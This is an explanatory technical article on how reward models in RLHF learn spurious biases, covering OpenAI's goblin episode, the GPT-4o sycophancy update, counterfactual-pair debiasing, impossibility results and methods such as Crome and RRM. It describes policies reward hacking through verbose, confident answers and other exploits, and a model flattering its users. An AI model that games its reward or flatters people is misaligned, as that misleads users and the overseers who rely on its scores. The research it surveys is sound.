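# Training reward models against biases nobody has named in advance

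## Reward models and the biases they learn

A reward model is a program trained to score a language model's responses. Developers use its scores in place of human judgement when they train the language model further, because people cannot read and grade every response that this training produces. The technique is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. A recurring weakness of reward models is that they also reward features that have little to do with quality. Researchers have known about some of these features, such as length, for years, but others come as a surprise.

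OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unexpected bias. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, for which OpenAI had trained its models with a separate reward signal meant to encourage playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. Staff then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for the outputs with those words.

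The habit also spread beyond the setting that OpenAI had rewarded. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, and a search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many more mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, needed a written instruction to limit mentions of goblins. The harm was slight, but nobody listing possible reward faults in 2025 would have included goblins, and OpenAI could only begin to fix the problem after somebody noticed the word.

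### Training on preference pairs

Reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to one prompt, and a person or another AI model has labeled the better one "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, while the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy.

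The scorer itself is usually a language model with one small addition. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, it reads the prompt and the whole response, and an extra layer converts its internal state at the last word-piece into a single number. Training adjusts that number with the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes the chance that people prefer one response to be the logistic function of the difference in scores:

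P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(s_chosen − s_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected)

Suppose the model gives the polite reply 2.0 and the curt one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the predicted probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would push the polite reply's score up relative to the curt one's about four and a half times as hard. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss, and a single reward score means nothing by itself.

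The loss in this formula falls whenever the model learns to use a property that helps predict which response people chose, whether or not that property makes the response better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection that many open reward models train on. When only one response in a pair had list-style structure, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. A reward model whose only input was whether a response was a list would minimise its loss by giving lists a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. Some of that bonus is deserved, since lists often do help, but it goes to every list, including those that make the answer worse.

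A spurious feature is a property that correlates with preference in the training data but doesn't make a response better. A reward model is biased when it consistently prefers responses with such a feature. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two responses to the question of why leaves change colour. One gives the correct explanation in two plain sentences. The other is long, with bold text and several paragraphs, and invents an "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the invented explanation slightly higher, at −3.0312 against −3.0468 for the correct one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap gives the two responses almost equal chances of being preferred, which makes the model a poor guide to which is better.

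*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) gives a computable definition of a bias across many responses. It uses pairs of responses that differ only in whether some attribute is present. The attribute is a bias if the reward model scores the versions with it higher on average, but a judge prefers those versions less than half the time. The judge is a person or a stronger model whose verdicts are used to check the reward model. A bias is therefore always a disagreement with some judge, and the finding is no more reliable than that judge's verdicts.

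### Optimising a policy against the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over many prompts. Most developers also subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts from a reference model, which is usually the policy before this stage of training. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's probability distribution over responses differs from the reference model's.

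This trade-off has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues derive from older models of human choice. At the optimum, the policy's probability of giving a response is proportional to the reference model's probability times e^(score/β). If two responses differ only in that one has a list, and the list adds 0.64 to its score, then with β at 1 the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the list version by 1.9, which matches the annotators' own odds of preferring it. With β at 0.2, it multiplies them by 1.9 to the fifth power, or about 25. A reference model that wrote lists half the time would turn into a policy that writes them 96% of the time. Real training may not reach the optimum, and real reward models score much more than lists, but a moderate preference in the data can still become nearly universal in the policy's responses.

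An exploit is a response, or a pattern in responses, that gets a high score without being good. Reward hacking happens when a policy finds enough exploits that its reward rises while real quality stalls or falls. Lambert separates this from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward also scores well on new prompts, but the score no longer matches what people wanted. Lambert's examples include verbose, confident answers that help nobody and the repetition of rare word-pieces that happen to raise the score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the proxy and the true reward grows predictably with the strength of optimisation. The KL penalty can slow this growth, but it doesn't correct the faulty score.

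Knowing about a bias does not help much unless someone also measures it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts how an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but no evaluation in the release process tracked it. The existing tests looked good, and although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, the company released it, then withdrew it within days.

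### Measuring and correcting a bias that has a name

The standard way to measure a reward model's biases is with counterfactual pairs, two versions of a response that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. Pairs are needed because features are correlated in ordinary responses. Long answers, for example, also tend to contain more lists and more facts.

Bharadwaj and colleagues built such pairs for five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o answer a question and then rewrite the answer to strengthen one feature, for example by adding technical terms. They then had it rewrite the rewrite to remove the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions with each other. Comparing the first rewrite with the original answer would also have picked up anything else the rewriting had changed. They used 100 questions per feature and took the majority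 of three human verdicts on each pair. For vagueness, where the questions required knowledge of language research, the three annotators were the authors themselves.

Skew is the share of pairs in which the model gives a higher score to the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the model and the human majority disagree. The models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1%. The four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon, and on 39.4% of pairs across all five features.

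The preference for structure, the most striking of these figures, is also the least worrying. People chose the structured versions about as often as the reward models did, and structure had the lowest miscalibration of the five, at around 15%. Length is a clearer fault, since people preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs. The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%. If the two had chosen independently at those rates, they would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' verdicts on jargon carried almost no information about which version people would prefer. The three commercial language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as evaluators were also biased, favouring the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

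To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected Skywork training pairs in which neither response showed the feature. GPT-4o added the feature to the rejected response, and the reward model was trained on the new pair with the original chosen response still marked as better. Each feature needed 500 to 1,000 of these synthetic pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss explains why this can work even though the two responses differ in much besides the feature. When the reward model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the loss is near zero and the model barely changes. When added jargon, for example, makes the model score the rejected response above the chosen one, the loss is large, and the easiest way for training to reduce it is to make the model stop rewarding jargon.

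Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average distance between model skew and human skew from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly moved. The gains were uneven, though:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
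| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the first two changes are clearly distinguishable from zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the slight worsening on structure and sycophancy to overcorrection. Before the correction, the reward models had matched people's preference for structure and had favored sycophancy less than people did. The synthetic pairs always place the feature in the losing response, so they push its score down whether or not it was too high. Correcting a bias therefore requires knowing how much of a feature people want, as well as which feature to correct.

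### Working without a list

That method starts from a list of features. Someone had to choose the five, write instructions for adding and removing each one, and find a way to detect it in the training data. Later methods that avoid retraining also start from a list. Shinoda and colleagues suppress the neurons whose activity tracks five predefined attributes, including exclamation marks and bold text. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edits a reward model's internal features after comparing responses with and without Markdown formatting. These methods could probably be used against goblins now that goblins are known, but none of them would have found the goblins. Listing a bias also doesn't guarantee that it can be removed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found that length, sycophancy and overconfidence biases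 persisted.

To train or correct a reward model against a bias they have not identified, developers first need a standard for judging when a score is wrong. The same feature can suit one answer but not another, as a goblin suits a fairy tale but not tax advice. The standard can be a description of what a good answer does. Alternatively, developers can train a weak model, one so limited in size, data or training time that it learns mainly the easiest patterns, and treat the patterns it relies on as likely shortcuts.

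Developers then search for responses, or small edits to responses, that the reward model scores high and the judge does not. This search can find biases that nobody would think to list. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that a leading reward model often gave higher scores to text with triple spaces between the words. Developers turn these findings into corrected preference pairs, retrain the reward model on them and search again. The process may converge, or each round may keep turning up new exploits. It can also produce bias substitution, in which correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another. A reward model that has only memorised the exploits it was shown will pass any test made from them. To find out whether it has improved in general, developers have to keep some groups of related biases out of both the training and the search, and test on those alone.

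## Whether a bias can be removed without saying what counts as one

An algorithm generally cannot work out which features are spurious from preference pairs alone, because the same pairs fit reward models that reward quite different things. A method that doesn't use a list of biases therefore needs other information, even if that is only an assumption built into the training code.

### Reward models that fit the same data

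Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of two features, correctness and length. In every training pair the better answer is correct, the other is wrong, and the better answer is also one unit longer. Annotators pick the better answer 88% of the time. The two answers differ by 1 on each feature, so the margin between their scores is just the sum of the two weights. A margin of 2 gives a predicted probability of 0.88, which fits the data perfectly, and many pairs of weights add up to 2. They only come apart when a policy writes a long wrong answer and the model has to compare it with a short correct one:

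| Weights (correctness, length) | Margin in every training pair | Margin of a longer wrong answer over a short correct one | Predicted chance that the wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | +2 | 0.88 |

More pairs of this kind would not help, since each gives the same constraint, that the weights sum to 2. The training procedure therefore determines the individual weights. Gradient descent starting from zero would raise both weights equally and stop at (1, 1). If the network represents length three times as strongly as correctness, the same procedure produces a margin that is 90% due to length, and the long wrong answer scores 1.6 higher than the short correct one.

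Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues built this situation in a robot simulator for *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026). Each scene had a large and a small cube, and the preferred behaviour was to handle the large one. In the picking task, the large cube was always red during training. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model ranked 98% of new pairs correctly when the colours stayed the same, but only 54% when they were swapped. A model working from camera images fell from 83% to 17%, so it was mostly choosing by colour. Using 2,000 pairs per task instead of 200 barely improved the standard models.

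Features in real preference data are rarely correlated perfectly. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) call the relevant condition latent positivity, which means that every combination of the features that affect the reward must have some chance of appearing in the data. Strong correlations satisfy this condition but make the features hard to separate with a realistic amount of data. They tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined a true reward from the two scores, hid the scores from the reward model and varied the correlation between them in the training data. On test pairs where the correlation was negative, accuracy fell from 64.5% with uncorrelated training data to 57.8% at a correlation of 0.9. On pairs that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an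 ordinary held-out test would hardly have shown the problem. The two scores have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset.

If the responses vary enough to measure both weights, and annotators prefer the longer of two equally correct answers, the weight on length accurately describes their choices. It is a bias only if length sways annotators who don't want longer answers. Better data doesn't settle whether that is so, because their choices look the same either way.

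Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. One of the simplest is that people want to do exactly what they do, and the theory that they want the opposite and reliably fail is about as complex as the sensible one. They conclude that separating values from errors takes "normative assumptions", which no amount of observed behaviour can supply. They study an agent acting over time, but the same ambiguity arises when annotators compare two texts.

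### The general impossibility results

Machine learning researchers have proved two related results, and how far each applies to preference data depends on its assumptions. One comes from *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018), which studied whether an algorithm can recover the separate factors behind unlabelled data. The theorem assumes at least two independent latent (unobserved) variables with a joint density. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations then mix every variable with every other and leave the joint distribution unchanged. For example, if correctness c and length l are independent standard normal variables, so are (c + l)/√2 and (c − l)/√2. An algorithm given only the resulting texts cannot determine which pair of variables produced them.

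Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify the good models without the true labels. They add that the theorem does not rule out success in practice if a method's assumptions happen to match the structure of the data. The theorem also concerns data without labels, whereas preference data has labels.

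In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) study labelled data that mixes several environments without recording which example came from which. They assume that the label depends on its direct causes, called "invariant" features, plus independent noise, and that the input is a one-to-one function of the invariant and spurious features. Under these assumptions, they prove that for any such dataset, another process could produce exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels, but with at least one of the spurious features being invariant.

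Their numerical example has two binary features. In one process, the label matches X₁ 75% of the time in both environments, and X₂ then matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the other process, the label matches X₂ 85% of the time, and X₁ then matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Mixing the environments in equal parts gives the same table of probabilities for both processes, with all three variables agreeing in 63.75% of cases. The features are not perfectly correlated here, so the difficulty is not limited to the worked example with length.

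Lin and colleagues turned the two processes into image datasets of coloured handwritten digits. In CMNIST the digit's shape is the invariant feature and its colour is spurious, and in MCOLOR the roles are reversed. They then tested how well several methods did once the spurious correlation changed:

| Method | Told the environments? | Test accuracy, CMNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
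| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF, which gives more weight to examples a shallow network gets wrong | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL, which infers environments from an ordinary model's errors | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which looks for features that predict equally well everywhere | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Each method without environment labels did badly on one of the datasets. EIIL treated colour as the shortcut, which led it to succeed on CMNIST and fail on MCOLOR.

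When this result is applied to reward models, length can count as "invariant". If annotators choose longer answers because they are longer, length is a direct cause of the label, and a method in this tradition would keep it even with perfect knowledge of the environments.

Some recent methods nevertheless train on preference labels alone. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a reward model's internal representation into a "causal" part, which alone determines the score, and a "non-causal" part. One loss term trains the causal part to predict preferences, and another compresses it. An adversary is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and the information it uses is removed from that part. Yang and colleagues report less sensitivity to length and sycophancy, but nothing in the objective refers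 to quality. If length predicts preference, the adversary drives it out of the non-causal part, while the preference loss rewards encoding it in the causal part. Only the compression term can counter this, and it removes length only if length improves the prediction too little to outweigh the penalty for encoding it. The method therefore assumes that spurious features can be dropped with little loss of predictive accuracy, which is false in the worked example.

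### A proof that uses differences between labellers

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that the non-spurious variables can sometimes be recovered without any measurement of the spurious ones. They get around the impossibility results by using several labellers. In their model, a prompt and response T determine n latent variables Z, and labeller k's reward is a weighted sum of some of them plus noise:

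Z = h(T), R_k = W_k Z + noise

Most of the weights in W_k are zero. Suppose one labeller responds to accuracy, clarity, length and bold text, and another to accuracy, clarity and flattery. Only accuracy and clarity influence both, so those are the variables to keep. The proof needs the following conditions:

- The distribution of a labeller's rewards determines its parameters, which holds for common families such as the Gaussian.
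- The latent variables take at least n linearly independent values.
- The labellers' weights include at least n linearly independent vectors.
- Among labellers who use the same variables, the weights obey no fixed linear relation, such as always counting accuracy and clarity equally.
- Every labeller's reward depends on every non-spurious variable.
- No spurious variable affects every labeller's reward.

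Under these conditions, a learner can find a representation that holds all the information in the non-spurious variables and nothing else. The proof also caps the number of nonzero weights per labeller and the number of shared variables the learner can use at their true values, which a developer would not know.

The method depends mostly on the last two conditions, and adding labellers makes one easier to meet and the other harder. With more labellers, it is more likely that somebody ignores bold text, but also that somebody never checks a citation. Citation accuracy then drops out of the shared set, and the method discards it as spurious. If every labeller responds to length, however, the method keeps length. Ng and colleagues acknowledge both points. If a single AI model labels all the data, everything it responds to counts as shared, because there are no other labellers.

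Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, offer some evidence on how much labellers differ. They analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. People differed consistently in how much weight they gave to several features, especially length, which is encouraging for the theorem. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, but the proof needs somebody who gives it none. Most participants had held only about six conversations, too few to estimate their individual weights well. Using personal information improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better model of everyone pooled together.

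The theorem also assumes numerical rewards for single texts, while preference data usually records a choice between two. If all the pairs differ by (1, 1), as in the worked example, each labeller's choices reveal only the sum of that labeller's weights, and adding labellers doesn't help. Labellers may also see different kinds of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated two groups, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When each group had labelled only its own kind of prompt, all three reward models they trained scored below 55% at predicting a group's choices on the other kind.

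Ng and colleagues did not test the theorem without a surrogate. Their method and experiments cover an easier case, in which developers have a surrogate S for the bias, such as response length, and so have already named it. The method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a few latent variables and then reconstructs it. The encoder, built on the language model BERT, outputs a "bias-free" group of variables and a "spurious" group, and a decoder built on GPT-2 rebuilds the text from both. The loss is:

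loss = reconstruction error + 0.1 × KL divergence from a prior that depends on S + 3 × statistical dependence between the bias-free group and S

A small network then learns, with the Bradley-Terry loss, to score responses using only the bias-free group. On synthetic data, the recovered variables and the true ones predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

To test for sycophancy, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to answers so that it usually appeared with the correct answer in training, then weakened that link in the tests. Their model's worst accuracy across the tests was 0.63, compared with 0.47 for a standard reward model. In a second experiment, on shoe reviews, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. Their model's worst accuracy there was 0.60, compared with 0.31 for the standard model. Random scoring got 0.49 in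 both experiments.

In an ablation on the shoe reviews, a reward model trained on both groups of variables reached 0.55. Most of the improvement over 0.31 therefore seems to come from the autoencoder's representation, not from discarding the spurious group. Discarding that group did reduce a direct measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

Ng and colleagues count a variable as bias-free only if it is statistically independent of the surrogate. In ordinary text, complete answers tend to be longer, so if length were the surrogate, completeness would wrongly count as spurious.

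### What can take the place of a list

The most direct substitute for a list of biases is a judge whose verdict overrides the reward model's score. This assumes that the judge does not make the same mistakes as the reward model. The commercial language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured sycophantic answers more than people did, so using one as the judge would approve much of the flattery that a search ought to catch. Choosing a judge also settles Armstrong and Mindermann's question by stipulation, because somebody has decided that this person's or model's considered verdict is what counts.

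Disagreement between reward models can be measured without deciding what counts as a bias. In the worked example, the three sets of weights agree on every training pair but give margins of −2, 0 and +2 on the long wrong answer. A wide spread of scores shows that the data left a question open, but not which model is right. This method also requires the models to have learned different things. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data and diverged on unfamiliar data. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more with each other, and they overestimated the quality of responses that one of them had ranked top. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) did find differences between ten reward models that shared one frozen language model and the same training data. But when the data favours longer answers, all the models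 are likely to learn that preference, and they will agree.

Developers can also describe what makes an answer good. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for instance, assumes in its formal argument that the true reward depends only on a set of causal attributes. If the description leaves out one of these attributes, a real improvement in it looks like a spurious feature. Descriptions can be hard to apply, too. Chen and colleagues found that people who said they valued an attribute tended to favour models that others saw as strong on it, but did not tend to favour responses that scored higher on text measures designed to capture it.

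An annotator's reason for a particular choice is a narrower kind of description. Hwang and colleagues attached the reason "the cube is larger" to their pairs and trained the reward model to explain the preference using the part of its representation that aligned with the reason. With two tasks, accuracy on picking after the colour swap was 82% with reasons and 60% without them. It was still 78% when only a quarter of the pairs had a reason. These reasons were generated automatically and were always true, but people's reasons may not be.

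Data from several sources can help if wanted features predict preference in the same way in every source and spurious ones do not. Lin and colleagues give two conditions for using side information such as the date or place of collection. It must add no information about the label once the invariant features are known, and for every spurious feature it must allow some split of the data in which that feature's relation to the label changes. On a task of detecting smiles in photographs, where smiling was correlated with gender, their worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one extra annotation, no better than ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven. This approach fails if every source shares the bias, or if people in different sources want different things. Pooling the data is also not enough. Hwang and colleagues' two tasks had opposite colours for the large cube, yet training on both raised accuracy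 on picking by only six points, from 54% to 60%. The model received a description of the task and could learn a different colour for each one.

Finally, developers can assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than quality and use a weak model to find them. This approach can fail when the easy feature is the right one, as EIIL did on MCOLOR.

### Features that are spurious only for some prompts

A numbered list helps in a how-to guide but is out of place in a letter of condolence. Suppose a list is worth +1 in a guide and −1 in a letter, and 80% of the training prompts ask for guides. A reward model with a single weight for lists would settle on about +0.57, and would reward lists in condolence letters too. Averaged over all the prompts, a judge would prefer the version with a list 64% of the time, so the model's preference for lists would not count as a bias under the definition Wang and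 colleagues use, though it clearly would among the letters alone. Setting the weight to zero would fix neither case, because guides with lists would not get the point they deserve and letters with lists would go unpenalized.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the same point about conciseness, since a summary should be more concise than a story. A reward model can learn such differences because it reads the prompt, but methods that remove a feature's effect on the score for every prompt prevent this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Bu and colleagues tested two ways to weaken the link between reward and length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

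Comparing sources of data can also lead developers to reject useful features. *UNMASK* (2026) searched preference data for surface patterns associated with the chosen response within each type of task. In maths, the phrase "step by step" multiplied the odds that a response was chosen by 3.75. In factual questions, section headings multiplied them by 2.83, and in precise instruction-following, none of the 95 patterns tested made a significant difference. A method that keeps only features with a stable effect across tasks would reject "step by step" as spurious, although showing the steps may be part of what makes a maths answer good. A judge who reads the prompt can tell whether a feature is useful for that task, provided developers look at the verdicts for each kind of prompt before averaging them.

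## Describing good answers instead of listing biases

Describing a good answer may be easier than listing everything that makes a bad one look good. A good explanation of global warming is accurate, complete and clear, but a bad one could score well because of anything from its length to a mention of goblins. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides causal methods into those that weaken the effect of spurious features on the score and those that strengthen the effect of the features that matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents Crome, a Google DeepMind method that relies mainly on the second approach. A language model describes what would make a good answer to each question, so nobody has to name a bias.

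### From a description to training pairs

Crome starts from a simple causal graph. An answer A to a question Q has causal attributes C(A), such as accuracy, and spurious attributes SP(A), such as length. The true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes:

R* = f(Q, C(A))

Crome assumes that correlations between spurious attributes and quality may change when the labellers or writers change, while the relation between causal attributes and reward stays the same. It also assumes that spurious attributes greatly outnumber causal ones, which is why it lists the causal ones.

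*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses a large language model, called the oracle, to list what matters in an answer. In the main experiments, the oracle was Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each question, it sees two answers and names five separate attributes, with weights that add up to 1. For a training question that asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming, the oracle listed accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). It then named concrete elements that raise or lower each attribute. For example, a reference to a table that the reader can't see lowers clarity.

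Next, the oracle rewrites the answers one attribute at a time, making the chosen answer worse and the rejected answer better. To lower accuracy in one example, it wrote that greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter. Each rewrite and its original form a new preference pair, in which the better version is preferred by construction. Another prompt checks that the target attribute changed substantially and the others did not. One rewrite meant to make the rejected answer more concise failed this check because it also removed the table's header row.

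### Why ties can teach indifference

The rewrites teach the reward model what to value, and Crome also trains it on what to ignore by taking two answers to the same question, attaching them to an unrelated question and labelling the pair a tie. In one pair, both answers name much the same themes in *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy by John Fletcher, but one describes them more fully and the other ends with a summarising sentence. Crome places both under a question about programming for RS232 and RS485, two standards for serial connections. Neither answer helps with that question, so any difference in their scores must come from something other than how well they answer it.

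Suppose an ordinary reward model scores the fuller answer 1.0 higher even under the question about serial connections. It then gives that answer a 73% chance of winning, when a tie calls for 50%. For a score difference d, the loss on a tie pair is:

tie loss = −½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when d is zero. At a difference of 1.0 it is 0.81, so training reduces the difference, whether it came from length, the summarising sentence or a word nobody had noticed. Crome adds this loss, with equal weight, to the Bradley-Terry loss on the original and rewritten pairs. (The printed formula has the sign of the tie term reversed, which would push tied scores apart.)

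In the earlier example with correctness and length, the preference data determined only that the two weights sum to 2. Adding a tie pair, in which two answers to an unrelated question should get equal rewards, determines each weight. Neither answer is correct, so their rewards differ by the weight on length times the difference in length. For answers of different lengths to tie, the weight on length must be zero, which leaves a weight of 2 for correctness. This method relies on the outside assumption that differences between two irrelevant answers should not matter.

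Many synthetic pairs would teach the model little, so Crome filters them. It keeps a pair only if an ordinary reward model's predicted probability is more than 0.2 away from the correct value. A tie pair therefore stays only if the ordinary model gives one answer a probability above 0.7, as in the example. In the tie pairs that remain, the ordinary model clearly prefers one irrelevant answer to the other, and that preference could reflect an unnamed bias. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

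An earlier method, *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), uses irrelevant answers without any description of quality. It gives each prompt six responses, two of its own and two from each of two other prompts, which allows 14 comparisons besides the original one. Eight of them pair one of the prompt's own responses with one from another prompt, and the prompt's own response is labeled the winner even if annotators had rejected it. The other six pair two responses from other prompts and are labeled ties. A response in bold text that won under its own prompt loses to the other prompts' own responses, so bold text becomes a poorer guide to which response wins. RRM's ties mostly compare texts on different topics, whereas Crome's compare answers to the same question, including an answer and its own rewrite.

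RRM raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues also trained policies on each model's rankings and measured how often the policies' responses beat GPT-4's, correcting for length. This win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary model and 52.5% with RRM. ODIN, a method that targets only length, reached 48.3%, so much of the improvement may have come from correcting an already known bias. Without the tie pairs, RRM still reached 51.7%. More direct evidence comes from a test in which Liu and colleagues planted a bias by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in training. RRM was less likely than the ordinary model to select responses with that phrase.

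Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their added pairs remove the effect of features that don't depend on the prompt. However, a reward model could satisfy all the added labels and still favor longer responses. It could prefer a relevant response to an irrelevant one, treat two irrelevant ones as tied, and choose the longer of two relevant ones. Choosing the longer one would help it predict the original pairs, where about 60% of the chosen responses were longer.

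Crome's tie pairs leave the same gap. If the score in the example is relevance multiplied by the weighted sum of correctness and length, the two answers in every tie pair score the same, whatever the weight on length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* itself explains that a model that wrongly rewards bullet points learns to reward them only when the content is relevant. Tie pairs can therefore remove a preference that applies to all answers, but not necessarily one that applies only to relevant answers.

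### How much Crome improves

The main comparison used three pairwise reward models trained on UltraFeedback, all starting from the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Pairwise models read two responses together and directly predict which is better. RewardBench was the general test, and reWordBench alters RewardBench items in ways that should not change which response is better.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
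|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| reWordBench, average | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, reported gains over RRM of up to 5.4 percentage points on average, 13.2 on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. The version published at ICLR 2026 revised these to 5.3, 12.4 and 7.1. RRM did worse on safety than the ordinary model, so Crome's safety gain over the ordinary model was smaller, at 9.7 points.

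Crome's gain over RRM also varied with the setup. A Crome model that gave each response its own Bradley-Terry score beat the equivalent RRM by 2.0 points on average but did 3.3 points worse on difficult chat. Pairwise models built on Qwen2.5-7B differed by only 1.1 points. On the newer RewardBench 2, Crome led RRM by 1.6 points but trailed it on maths and on following precise instructions.

The reWordBench gains were uneven too. In the main comparison, Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration, and its average lead across all 23 was 9.1 points. Four kinds accounted for nearly three quarters of the total gain: three that added jailbreak instructions to safety prompts and one that swapped the usual formats of maths answers. When the alteration appended the losing piece of code to the winning one, and vice versa, Crome scored 31 points lower than RRM.

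To find out which training pairs mattered, Crome's developers trained versions with different kinds of tie. The table gives the difference from RRM in percentage points:

| Added to the original data | RewardBench average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Rewrites, and ties under an unrelated question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
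| Rewrites, and ties between an answer and its paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Rewrites, and ties with a worse answer improved to match the better one | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +12.5 |

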